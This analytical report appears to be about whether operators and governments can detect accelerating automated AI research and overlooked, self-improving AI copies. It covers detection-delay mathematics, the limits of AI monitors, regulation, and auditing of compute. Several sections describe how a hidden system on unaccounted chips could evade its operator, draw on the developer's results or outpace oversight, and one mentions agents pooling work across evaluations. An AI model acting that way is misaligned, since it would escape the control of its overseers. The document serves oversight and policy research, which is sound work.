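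By August, the main question had become acceleration short of full automation. Anthropic said in its public report that month that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR could also read the private version, which Brinsa describes as less certain. The central estimate in that version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above 2. METR calculated a 1.97-fold acceleration from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

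In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models had been low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Early that month, Anthropic stated in a filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra interprets METR's assessment to mean that Anthropic had already met it.

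None of this shows that Anthropic misread its data. The gap between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so the measurements could show that the company was near the threshold, but not which side it was on or when it crossed. How a rule set at exactly 2 works in practice therefore depends on whether the company acts as soon as a value of 2 is plausible or waits until it is likely. By METR's account, a value of 2 had probably become plausible by July.

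Experts outside the company were less accurate. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. These forecasters study the subject full-time, but they had few figures from inside the companies.

### What is left when nobody measures the system?

Nearly all these methods require access to the system. Nobody can benchmark a copy that they don't know is running, and a hidden system has no staff to survey. The operator could only estimate its abilities from those of a known model.

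Suppose a copy of a known model began improving itself unnoticed six months ago. The operator might assume that it has improved as fast as the company's own models. With METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate, the copy would now be 7 to 17 months ahead of the known version, measured in progress at the old rate. But that range comes from a company with its own researchers and many chips. A copy with neither may have barely improved, so the lower end should be close to zero. The copy might also have exceeded the upper end by finding something that the company missed. The error in this estimate would grow every month, because the operator would have no new test results to correct it.

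Some of the fourteen indicators would still be useful, mainly those that describe the operator rather than the system. The operator can stage attempts by a system to work against the company and measure how often its monitoring detects them, even without knowing whether a hidden system exists. In a three-week exercise in 2026, which Bot Mutiny mentions, METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in how OpenAI monitored its internal agents. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its working systems, though METR has not checked this.

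Operators could use compute records to work out the maximum size of a hidden system. If the operator of a cluster like Colossus 2 could reliably account for 99% of its 440,000 chips, a hidden system there could use no more than about 4,400. From that limit, the operator could estimate how many AI researchers the system could run and how large its experiments could be, without testing the system. The limit would not show how capable the system was or how quickly it was improving.

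## How fast would progress have to be to outrun the people watching it?

What an operator knows about a system is always somewhat out of date. How much this matters depends on the detection delay and on how long the system takes to double in capability. If the doubling time stays constant, the system is ahead of the operator's knowledge by a factor of

2^(detection delay ÷ doubling time)

Suppose the detection delay is two months. At 4.5 months per doubling, the figure Chan and colleagues use for recent software progress, the system is about 1.4 times as good as the operator thinks. If progress becomes ten times as fast, a doubling takes about two weeks, and with the same delay the system is about 22 times as good as the operator thinks. Cutting the delay to one week would bring that factor back to about 1.4.

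| Detection delay | Doubling every 4.5 months | Doubling every 2 months | Doubling every 0.45 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 1.04 | 1.08 | 1.4 |
| One month | 1.2 | 1.4 | 4.7 |
| Two months | 1.4 | 2 | 22 |
| Six months | 2.5 | 8 | About 10,000 |

When the delay equals the doubling time, the operator misses one doubling. With a two-month delay, this happens once progress is 2.25 times as fast as the 4.5-month rate. Anthropic may already have been close to that speed in October 2026, when Cotra estimates its software was improving two to three times as fast as before. At those speeds, an operator with a two-month delay would miss a 1.9- to 2.5-fold improvement.

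### What the formula leaves out

If progress is steady, an operator can correct for a known delay by assuming that the system is now 1.4 times as good as the last test showed. This fails if the operator doesn't know how fast the system is improving, as is usually the case with a hidden system.

The formula also assumes that the doubling time stays the same during the delay. In the accelerating case from Chan and colleagues' example, the equation reaches infinity 1.7 months after the ninth doubling, which is less than the two-month delay. Real progress would slow down before then, but the formula can still greatly understate the gap while progress is accelerating.

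Progress may also come in jumps. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) replaces the smooth growth equation with separate improvements that arrive at random times, each making the next likely to arrive sooner. It then calculates how long an ideal observer, who sees every improvement as it happens, would need to tell acceleration from steady growth with at most a 5% chance of error either way.

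| Size of each improvement | Improvements the observer must see | Average time this takes | Average time left before the model reaches infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 months | 10.1 months |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months |
| Doubling | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months |
| Tenfold | 5 | 24.9 months | 0.3 months |

An observer can detect acceleration early when progress comes in many small improvements. When it comes in a few large ones, a lucky streak looks much like acceleration, so the observer has to wait, and faster tests don't help. The observer also has an unrealistic advantage, since it knows the initial rate of progress and exactly how strong the acceleration would be. Li and colleagues' calculations suggest that an observer who didn't know the initial rate would need about 1.6 times as many improvements, though they haven't proved this. They present all these figures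 as illustrations of the mathematics, not as forecasts.

In the growth equation, a 22-fold gain in software quality means that the same chips can do the work of 22 times as many AI researchers, not that the system is 22 times as clever. Chan and colleagues call it frustratingly unclear how a single number should combine systems that need less compute to run with systems that can do more. Ord gives the example of chess programs, where the same progress shows up as a roughly straight-line rise in ratings and as exponential growth in the odds of beating a fixed opponent.

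Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a doubling of efficiency is worth about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so a factor of 1.4 is worth about 2 points and a factor of 22 about 20. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8 are 16 points apart. An operator 2 points behind would have a slightly outdated picture of its system, while one 20 points behind would be making decisions based on a far less capable system than the one it actually had.

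### Where the time goes

To understand a change, operators have to run tests, read the results, connect them with what other teams have seen and decide what to do. Automated tests can be quick, but measurement error adds to the delay because a small change doesn't show up until it has grown.

Careful reading takes longer. METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report in May, and its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, which had appeared by then. Anthropic's August report covered events only up to July 15. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, wrote that a month's lag would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seemed long. Anthropic's own delay was probably shorter than these formal documents suggest, because its staff knew about the newer models well before outsiders read about them.

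Different teams may each hold part of the evidence. OpenAI's agents pooled their work across separate evaluations. According to OpenAI, one team saw some of this in late May, but the leaders who handled a related incident on July 5 did not know what it meant. Staff also have to judge how serious a signal is. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) recounts that after an alert on June 27, staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. Most of the 68 days between the first sign and the decisive alert therefore passed after somebody at the company had noticed something. At ten times the recent speed, a 68-day delay would hide progress by a factor of about 31.

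Operators also have to know soon enough to act, so the time a response takes matters too. In Li and colleagues' model with doubling-sized improvements, to have a 95% chance of being ready in time, a twelve-month response must start while doublings still take at least 5.6 months on average. Doublings take 4.5 months at the start of their example, so a twelve-month response would already be too late. A one-month response could wait until doublings took about two weeks.

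### More than people can read

Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, argues that automated researchers will write far more than people can read. He imagines 10,000 AI agents that each produce 1,000 tokens a second, or about a trillion tokens a day in total. A thousand people who read 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week would read about 100 million words a day, roughly a ten-thousandth of that output. To have any idea of what all the agents are doing, they would need AI systems to summarise the work first. Those summaries would have to be as compressed as a 150,000-word novel cut to 15 words.

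Lermen expects the ratio to rise to about a million by September 2030, because the world's AI computing capacity has been doubling every seven months. If capacity instead doubled every nine months, the rate Epoch AI reported for newly sold chips in October 2026, the ratio would reach about 400,000. The exact number of agents doesn't matter much. OpenAI's inference compute can already generate about ten times as many tokens a day as Lermen assumes.

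Nobody reads everything that a large company's staff write either. A manager can check results and sample the work, but sampling works well only for common problems. People who read a random ten-thousandth of the records would probably notice a problem that occurs in 20,000 of them, but they would have only about a 1% chance of seeing one that occurs in only 100 records.

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, think that the volume of AI output will overwhelm human reviewers long before the work becomes too difficult for experts to understand. They quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They also studied leading open-source AI projects up to June 2026 and found that the amount of code had grown while human reviewers wrote fewer comments per line, and far fewer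 on code from automated accounts. This is what one would expect if reviewers were running out of time, but comments are an imperfect measure because a reviewer can read code carefully and have nothing to say. Practices inside AI companies may also differ.

People also tend to check a system less once it has been right a few times, as Lermen points out. They may even lose the skill to check it. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments in which programmers who used AI to work with an unfamiliar software library understood it less well and became worse at finding errors.

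Work that the operator could see if it looked can still be hidden in practice, because there may be too much to read. A job on the operator's own chips may leave complete records without anyone knowing what it did. Even a small pocket of hidden computing power, with a thousandth of OpenAI's capacity, would produce about ten billion tokens a day, roughly a hundred times what Lermen's 1,000 readers could read.

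### Can AI monitors keep up?

Operators can use AI to do the reading. Chan, Padarath and colleagues point out that AI agents can work under continuous monitoring, which would be impractical or unacceptable for human staff. AI monitors also get faster as the technology improves. If the detection delay shrinks in the same proportion as the doubling time, the factor in the formula stays at 1.4 however fast progress becomes.

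For that to happen, every part of the delay has to shrink, including the parts that involve people. As an invented example, suppose an eight-week delay consists of one week for tests, one for reading the results, three for connecting evidence from different teams and three for deciding. At ten times the recent speed, this delay hides a factor of 17. If AI makes testing and reading instantaneous but the other steps still take six weeks, the hidden factor is about 8. To get back to the original gap, the operator would have to complete all four steps in less than six days. It could let AI systems make some of the decisions, but then people would learn about them only afterwards.

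The monitors must also be capable enough. In an experiment that METR described in February 2026, detection accuracy depended on how strong the monitoring model was relative to the agent it watched. An operator that used an old, cheap model to watch its newest agents could get quick reports that omitted important problems. Monitors also have to be trustworthy, which is difficult to establish. Lermen notes that safety researchers are still trying to build a reliable AI overseer. Chan and colleagues regard oversight by AI as an unsolved problem too, and add that recent generations of AI systems have become harder to oversee.

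Li and colleagues model this race mathematically, with a fixed share of the AI workforce improving oversight and the rest improving capabilities. Each kind of research has its own λ (the benefit of extra labour) and β (how quickly ideas get harder to find). If λ − β is larger for oversight, oversight eventually pulls ahead, and if it is smaller, oversight falls further and further behind. Unless the two values are equal, the share of labour devoted to oversight doesn't change whether oversight ends up ahead in the long run. A larger share still gives operators more time, which may be what matters most in practice.

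Nobody has measured these values for oversight research. Lermen is pessimistic because capability research has clear scores, such as the share of programming tasks a model solves, while properties such as honesty are hard to define and test. If he is right, automation would help oversight less than it helps capabilities.

An operator can also keep the gap small by slowing progress down. Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors pick pieces of research and ask the people responsible to explain them without AI help. Work on a piece would stop if nobody understood it well enough, and resume once somebody did. This would keep research from outpacing human understanding, but only research that the auditors know about. Faster monitors have the same limitation, since they can't read records they never receive.

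### A hidden system against its operator

A hidden system also competes with its operator, who can run the same self-improvement loop openly. If a hidden pocket contains a thousandth of a developer's compute and the developer uses the rest, the pocket has about a thousandth as many AI researchers and a thousandth as much compute for experiments. Its research effort is therefore about a thousandth of the developer's, whether or not more researchers can make up for fewer experiments.

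In Ord's version of the growth equation, the speed of progress is proportional to compute raised to the power λ. If λ is 1, the hidden system progresses at a thousandth of the developer's speed, so it improves by only 0.07% while the developer doubles the quality of its software. If λ is 0.5, the developer's huge workforce duplicates much of its own work, and the hidden system progresses at about 1/32 of the developer's speed but still improves by only about 2% in the same time.

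The developer then starts the next doubling with better software, and the gap widens. Ord expects self-improvement to increase one company's lead over a rival a few months behind in the same way. The formula for the detection delay also shows how quickly a hidden copy that barely improves would fall behind. At the recent pace of progress, the developer's system would be 2.5 times as good as the copy after six months, and at ten times that pace it would be about 10,000 times as good.

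A private discovery could still put the hidden system ahead. If discoveries were proportional to effort, the hidden system would make about one in a thousand of them. Suppose it got lucky and found a way to make its software four times as efficient. The developer would need two doublings to catch up, which would take nine months at the recent pace but less than one month at ten times that pace. A lasting lead would take a much bigger discovery, because the hidden system's software would have to become about a thousand times as efficient just to run as many AI researchers as the developer.

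Access to the developer's results would help more. A hidden system that could read them would get nearly every improvement the developer made and could add its own discoveries, which it wouldn't share. It might then stay slightly ahead for a long time with very little compute. But it would need continuing access, and each contact with the developer's network would give someone another chance to notice. Many of the results would also be useless to it without the compute to train a new model.

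A small pocket of hidden compute would gain little while the developer paused its own project. If the developer's full compute can produce a doubling in 4.5 months, a pocket with a thousandth of it would improve by 0.2% (if λ is 1) to 6% (if λ is 0.5) during a one-year pause. A pocket with a tenth of the compute would improve by 20% to 80%. Before a long pause, it therefore matters more whether the operator has overlooked a tenth of its chips than a thousandth.

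### How long training runs limit sudden change

The developer's advantage is smaller if progress has to wait for something that extra chips can't speed up, such as training a new model, which can take three months or more. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch* (2025), a rough research note, argues that retraining would probably delay a software intelligence explosion rather than stop it. In its estimates, if the first training run takes 100 days, the explosion takes about three times as long as it would without retraining, and lasts more than ten months unless the assumptions are very extreme. If the first run takes 30 days, the explosion takes about twice as long as it would without retraining, and lasts more than seven months.

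Growth can be extremely fast even with a fixed delay between an improvement and its use in research. With a three-month delay and Chan and colleagues' values, Li and colleagues find that the total number of doublings eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. At that rate, a system that had gone through 10 doublings would reach 20 about six months later and 40 about six months after that.

Long training runs help an operator whose detection delay is shorter than the run, because the operator can study each model before the next one is ready. But long runs don't limit how much better the next model is. If research becomes ten times as fast while training still takes three months, each new model incorporates ten times as much progress. Ord warns that such large steps would leave people no chance to learn from the mistakes of moderately powerful systems.

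A small pocket of hidden chips could not complete a large training run in a practical amount of time. If the developer trained a model in three months on a tenth of its chips, the same run would take 25 years on a thousandth of its chips. A sudden change in the hidden system would therefore have to come from quick improvements to an existing model or from copying a new one that the developer had already trained. In the second case, the developer would at least have its own test results for that model, even if it didn't know where the copy was running.

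## Could anyone outside the company notice?

Outsiders might miss an acceleration because the company keeps quiet about it or hasn't noticed it either. If the company is keeping quiet, its staff already know about the acceleration, and someone would have to get them to disclose it. But if the company hasn't noticed, its own records may be wrong, so outsiders need evidence from another source.

### Why internal use is hard to see

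AI companies use new systems for their own research before releasing them, and some systems may never reach the public. A release attracts attention from users, researchers, journalists and competitors. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that internal use attracts no such attention, so governments mostly learn what the company chooses to tell them.

The version that staff use can also differ from the one the public eventually gets. It may have fewer restrictions, and it may be able to read the company's code, start training runs and give instructions to other AI systems. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) quotes two researchers who co-wrote Chan and colleagues' paper as saying that companies have often not deployed safeguards for internal use. Tests of the released version therefore only partly show what the internal one can do.

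The lag between internal use and public release matters more as progress speeds up. Suppose a company uses each model internally for three months before releasing it. If software quality doubles every 4.5 months, it improves 1.6-fold before the public sees the model. If progress is ten times faster, it improves about 100-fold.

*When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that outside knowledge of automated AI research depended almost entirely on patchy, voluntary disclosures. The companies disclosed more during the year. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, OpenAI argued in September that information about risks and safeguards was not enough, and that the public also needed to understand how AI was driving research inside the leading companies.

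Anthropic published its own figures later that month. According to 吕 (2026), in *Anthropic公开AI研发自动化数据，透明化压力给到OpenAI等竞品*, about 30,000 AI agents were working on research and engineering at the company at any one time. They made more than a billion decisions in August, and a monitor that checks actions in advance blocked about 0.002% of them, or roughly 20,000. Another monitor flags about 100,000 conversations a week, and people review the 50 or so most serious. Outsiders could not have worked out these figures themselves. Anthropic concedes that comparisons between companies would need common methods and outside verification.

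吕 expects the figures to put pressure on competitors, since a company that publishes nothing may look as if it is hiding something. But companies can also become less open. A July report by the Future of Life Institute, covered in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), found that the largest AI companies had weakened important safety commitments. In October, Perrigo's TIME article *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* (2026) presented a new report on the companies' self-improvement work as a rare look at what they were doing.

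### What the law requires

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both from 2025, explicitly regulate internal use. The European Union's AI Act also covers some internal use, and a Code of Practice explains how developers of general-purpose models can comply. Kwon and Casper compared the rules as they stood in January 2026.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | AI Act and Code of Practice (EU) |
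|---|---|---|---|
| What regulators regularly receive about internal use | A confidential risk summary every quarter | A confidential risk summary every quarter | Mainly a high-level description of the company's safety process |
| What prompts an update in between | A change that the company's own criteria count as substantial | A change that the company's own criteria count as substantial | A change in capabilities that the company considers material |
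| Reporting of serious incidents | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Required even if the model is never released |

Both American laws require the main public reports only when a developer deploys a model, which they define as making it available to a third party. A large developer must also publish a safety framework explaining how it assesses catastrophic risk from using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. This comes close to the hidden-compute scenario, but the developer only has to describe how it assesses the risk, not show that it can account for all its chips.

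The company must also review its risk assessments before it uses a model "extensively" internally. Neither law defines the word, which could refer to how long staff have used the model, how much work it does or how much the company relies on the results. A model can gradually go from being an experiment to something the whole research programme depends on, with no obvious day when extensive use began.

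The quarterly summaries are the most regular source of information, but they don't include the underlying test data, and neither law gives regulators an independent way to check them. They can also go out of date quickly, because the three months between summaries is as long as the lag in the example above.

In Europe, the rules apply when a company puts an AI system into service for its own use. The Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research, but Kwon and Casper think that work on the next commercial model should not qualify. The Code asks companies to assess a model throughout its life and to reassess it when its training compute, inference compute or access to tools changes, but a company can't respond to a change in compute that it doesn't know about. Regulators receive detailed reports on a model's capabilities only when the company places it on the market. Internal use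 may count as placing it on the market if the company has built the model into a larger system, but nobody has tested that reading.

Incident reports have a similar limit, because a company must notice an incident before it can report it. Staff may notice problems that managers have missed or ignored. SB 53 protects some of them from retaliation and gives them an anonymous way to raise concerns, but it covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who finds unexplained computing jobs while accounting for a cluster's use might not be covered. The RAISE Act has no equivalent protection, but it requires large developers to register with the state. Regulators can use the register to find out which companies to question, but not which internal systems to ask about.

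These gaps remained in September 2026, when Chan and colleagues wrote that existing reporting rules either don't adequately cover the use of AI in internal research or don't specify which indicators companies must report.

### The White House accord

The American government has also negotiated voluntary commitments. On December 3, 2026, its AI task force met the six companies that had signed an accord with President Trump in September. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* lists them as SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. By December 31, each company is to have both an internal team and an external auditor monitoring the safety of its models. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies also agreed on January dates for control standards and board reviews.

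*Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026) reports that the accord is nonbinding, and *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) notes that a company faces no penalty for missing a date. How much the auditors could notice will depend on whether they can examine unreleased models and compute records, and on whom they may tell about their findings. The January standards could settle these questions, but the hiring deadline does not. An auditor paid by the company it audits also has a reason to be lenient. METR avoided that problem at Anthropic by taking no payment, but Anthropic could still redact METR's report.

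### Would a secret intelligence explosion stay secret?

A company in the middle of an intelligence explosion might keep it secret for fear that competitors would race harder, a foreign government would try to steal its models, or its own government would shut it down or take it over. Its government might also want secrecy if officials saw the technology as a military advantage.

Those who think such a secret could last argue that if AI systems did most of the research, few people would need to know how fast it was going. A software intelligence explosion also requires no new chips, and a data centre full of AI researchers looks much like one that serves customers. The company could keep selling older models to pay its bills, and it might have to keep the secret for only a few months.

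The usual reply is that staff, spending and competition would reveal an intelligence explosion to outsiders. Staff have already shown that they are willing to speak up. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. It seems unlikely that all of them would keep quiet about an intelligence explosion at their own company. But anyone who announced one would need strong evidence, because the public has heard many exaggerated claims about AI.

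Spending is a weaker clue. Outsiders can see that a company has bought a large number of chips, but they would also need to know how many of those chips its customers are using. Raising money also makes secrecy harder, because investors want to see products and revenue, and a company that sells shares to the public has to disclose important risks in its filings. Cotra notes that Anthropic warned in such a filing that it was close to its threshold for dramatic acceleration.

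Competition also discourages secrecy, at least at first. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate from May 2026 that openly available models were only four months behind the best closed ones. A company that stopped releasing its best models would soon be selling products no better than free ones. This pressure weakens once the company gains more from faster research than from its customers. But if only one or two companies had enough compute to reach that point, governments would have few places to watch.

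Whether outsiders would notice depends largely on how long the company has to keep the secret. In Chan and colleagues' worked example, progress becomes ten times as fast about 17 months after AI takes over all the research. A company covered by SB 53 would have to file at least five quarterly summaries in that time, and in each one it would have to either mention the acceleration or mislead the regulator. It seems unlikely that a company could hide the acceleration itself for that long, but hiding its size would be much easier and might take no effort. Even full-time forecasters underestimated Anthropic's acceleration in 2026, although the company had been publishing figures on its progress all year.

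None of these clues would help much in detecting a system that the operator has overlooked, because such a system doesn't need investors or customers and has no colleagues who could tell the press.

### Proposals for a better view

Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report a standard set of indicators to officials and outside auditors. These would include the share of research that AI systems do and how quickly algorithms are becoming more efficient. Companies would also report how they divide their research budget between people, experiments and AI labour, which would improve estimates of *r*. They would also report incidents involving internal systems and how they decide to use such systems more widely. Governments could also fund independent organisations able to take the measurements.

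The paper also suggests two stronger measures. Independent evaluators could test an AI system before the company starts using it internally, instead of shortly before its release. Or auditors could work inside the company, much as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors at nuclear plants. Chan and colleagues think the strictest rules make the most sense for companies whose systems are the best at AI research or exceed some threshold of ability.

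The audits themselves would cost little. Repeating METR's assessment of Anthropic at six companies every quarter would take about 15 people, which is almost nothing compared with what those companies spend on compute. Delay is a bigger problem. If software improved at ten times its recent pace, a two-week evaluation before internal use would hold up about one doubling of software quality, so companies would be most reluctant to wait when progress was fastest.

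Outside assessments can also be too slow to be useful. The *Technical primer* that the British government's AI Security Institute published in November 2026 warns that faster progress could outpace people's ability to measure capabilities and assess risks. Auditors already inside the company could work faster because they wouldn't have to negotiate access or learn how the company works each time.

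They would also see research methods that are very valuable to competitors, and a leak could speed up the whole industry. Reporting confidentially to a regulator reduces this risk, but the public then has to trust the regulator.

Governments could abuse the information, too. Chan and colleagues warn that badly designed powers could allow a government to slow down research at every company except a favoured one. Their warning is about controls on the pace of research, not reporting, but such favouritism would be easier for a government that knew exactly how far each company had got. Secrecy has a similar danger, because a few people with secret access to the most capable systems could threaten existing institutions. Sharing reports among several independent bodies would make either kind of abuse harder, but it would also mean more people could leak them.

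### Which measures would reveal compute the operator has missed?

Most of these measures start from what the operator knows. If the company's records mislabel a job, a report based on them will repeat the mistake. The table compares how the measures would work in the two situations.

| Measure | If the company conceals an acceleration | If the operator has overlooked a system |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly summaries | Helps only if the company is honest | No help |
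| Standard indicators | Helps if somebody checks the figures | Helps only if the totals don't add up |
| Evaluation before internal use | Helps | No help, because evaluators test only the models they receive |
| Auditors inside the company | Helps | Helps if they inspect chips as well as documents |
| Oversight of data centres | Helps a little | Helps at the sites it covers |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Little help | Helps with rented machines |

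Auditors inside a company could pick chips at random and check what each one is running. If hidden work occupies 1% of a cluster, a sample of 300 chips has a 95% chance of including at least one that is doing hidden work. The $50 million pocket would take up about 0.2% of a cluster the size of Colossus 2, so the auditors would have to check about 1,500 chips for the same chance. They would also have to test what each job does, for instance by rerunning part of it.

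Comparing a site's electricity use with its declared work would be easier, but it would reveal the same pocket of hidden computing only if the two totals could be matched to within 0.2%. It is therefore better suited to finding large pockets. At a shared site, the owner and tenants would also have to pool their information.

Chan and colleagues propose closer oversight of data centres that do automated AI research. They also propose that data centre operators and AI companies draw up procedures together for responding to incidents. These measures rely less on the developer's own records than any other part of the plan. They could also help when a copy of a model is running on somebody else's machines. The owner of those machines may be the first to see an unexplained job, but without such a procedure might not know which AI company to call.
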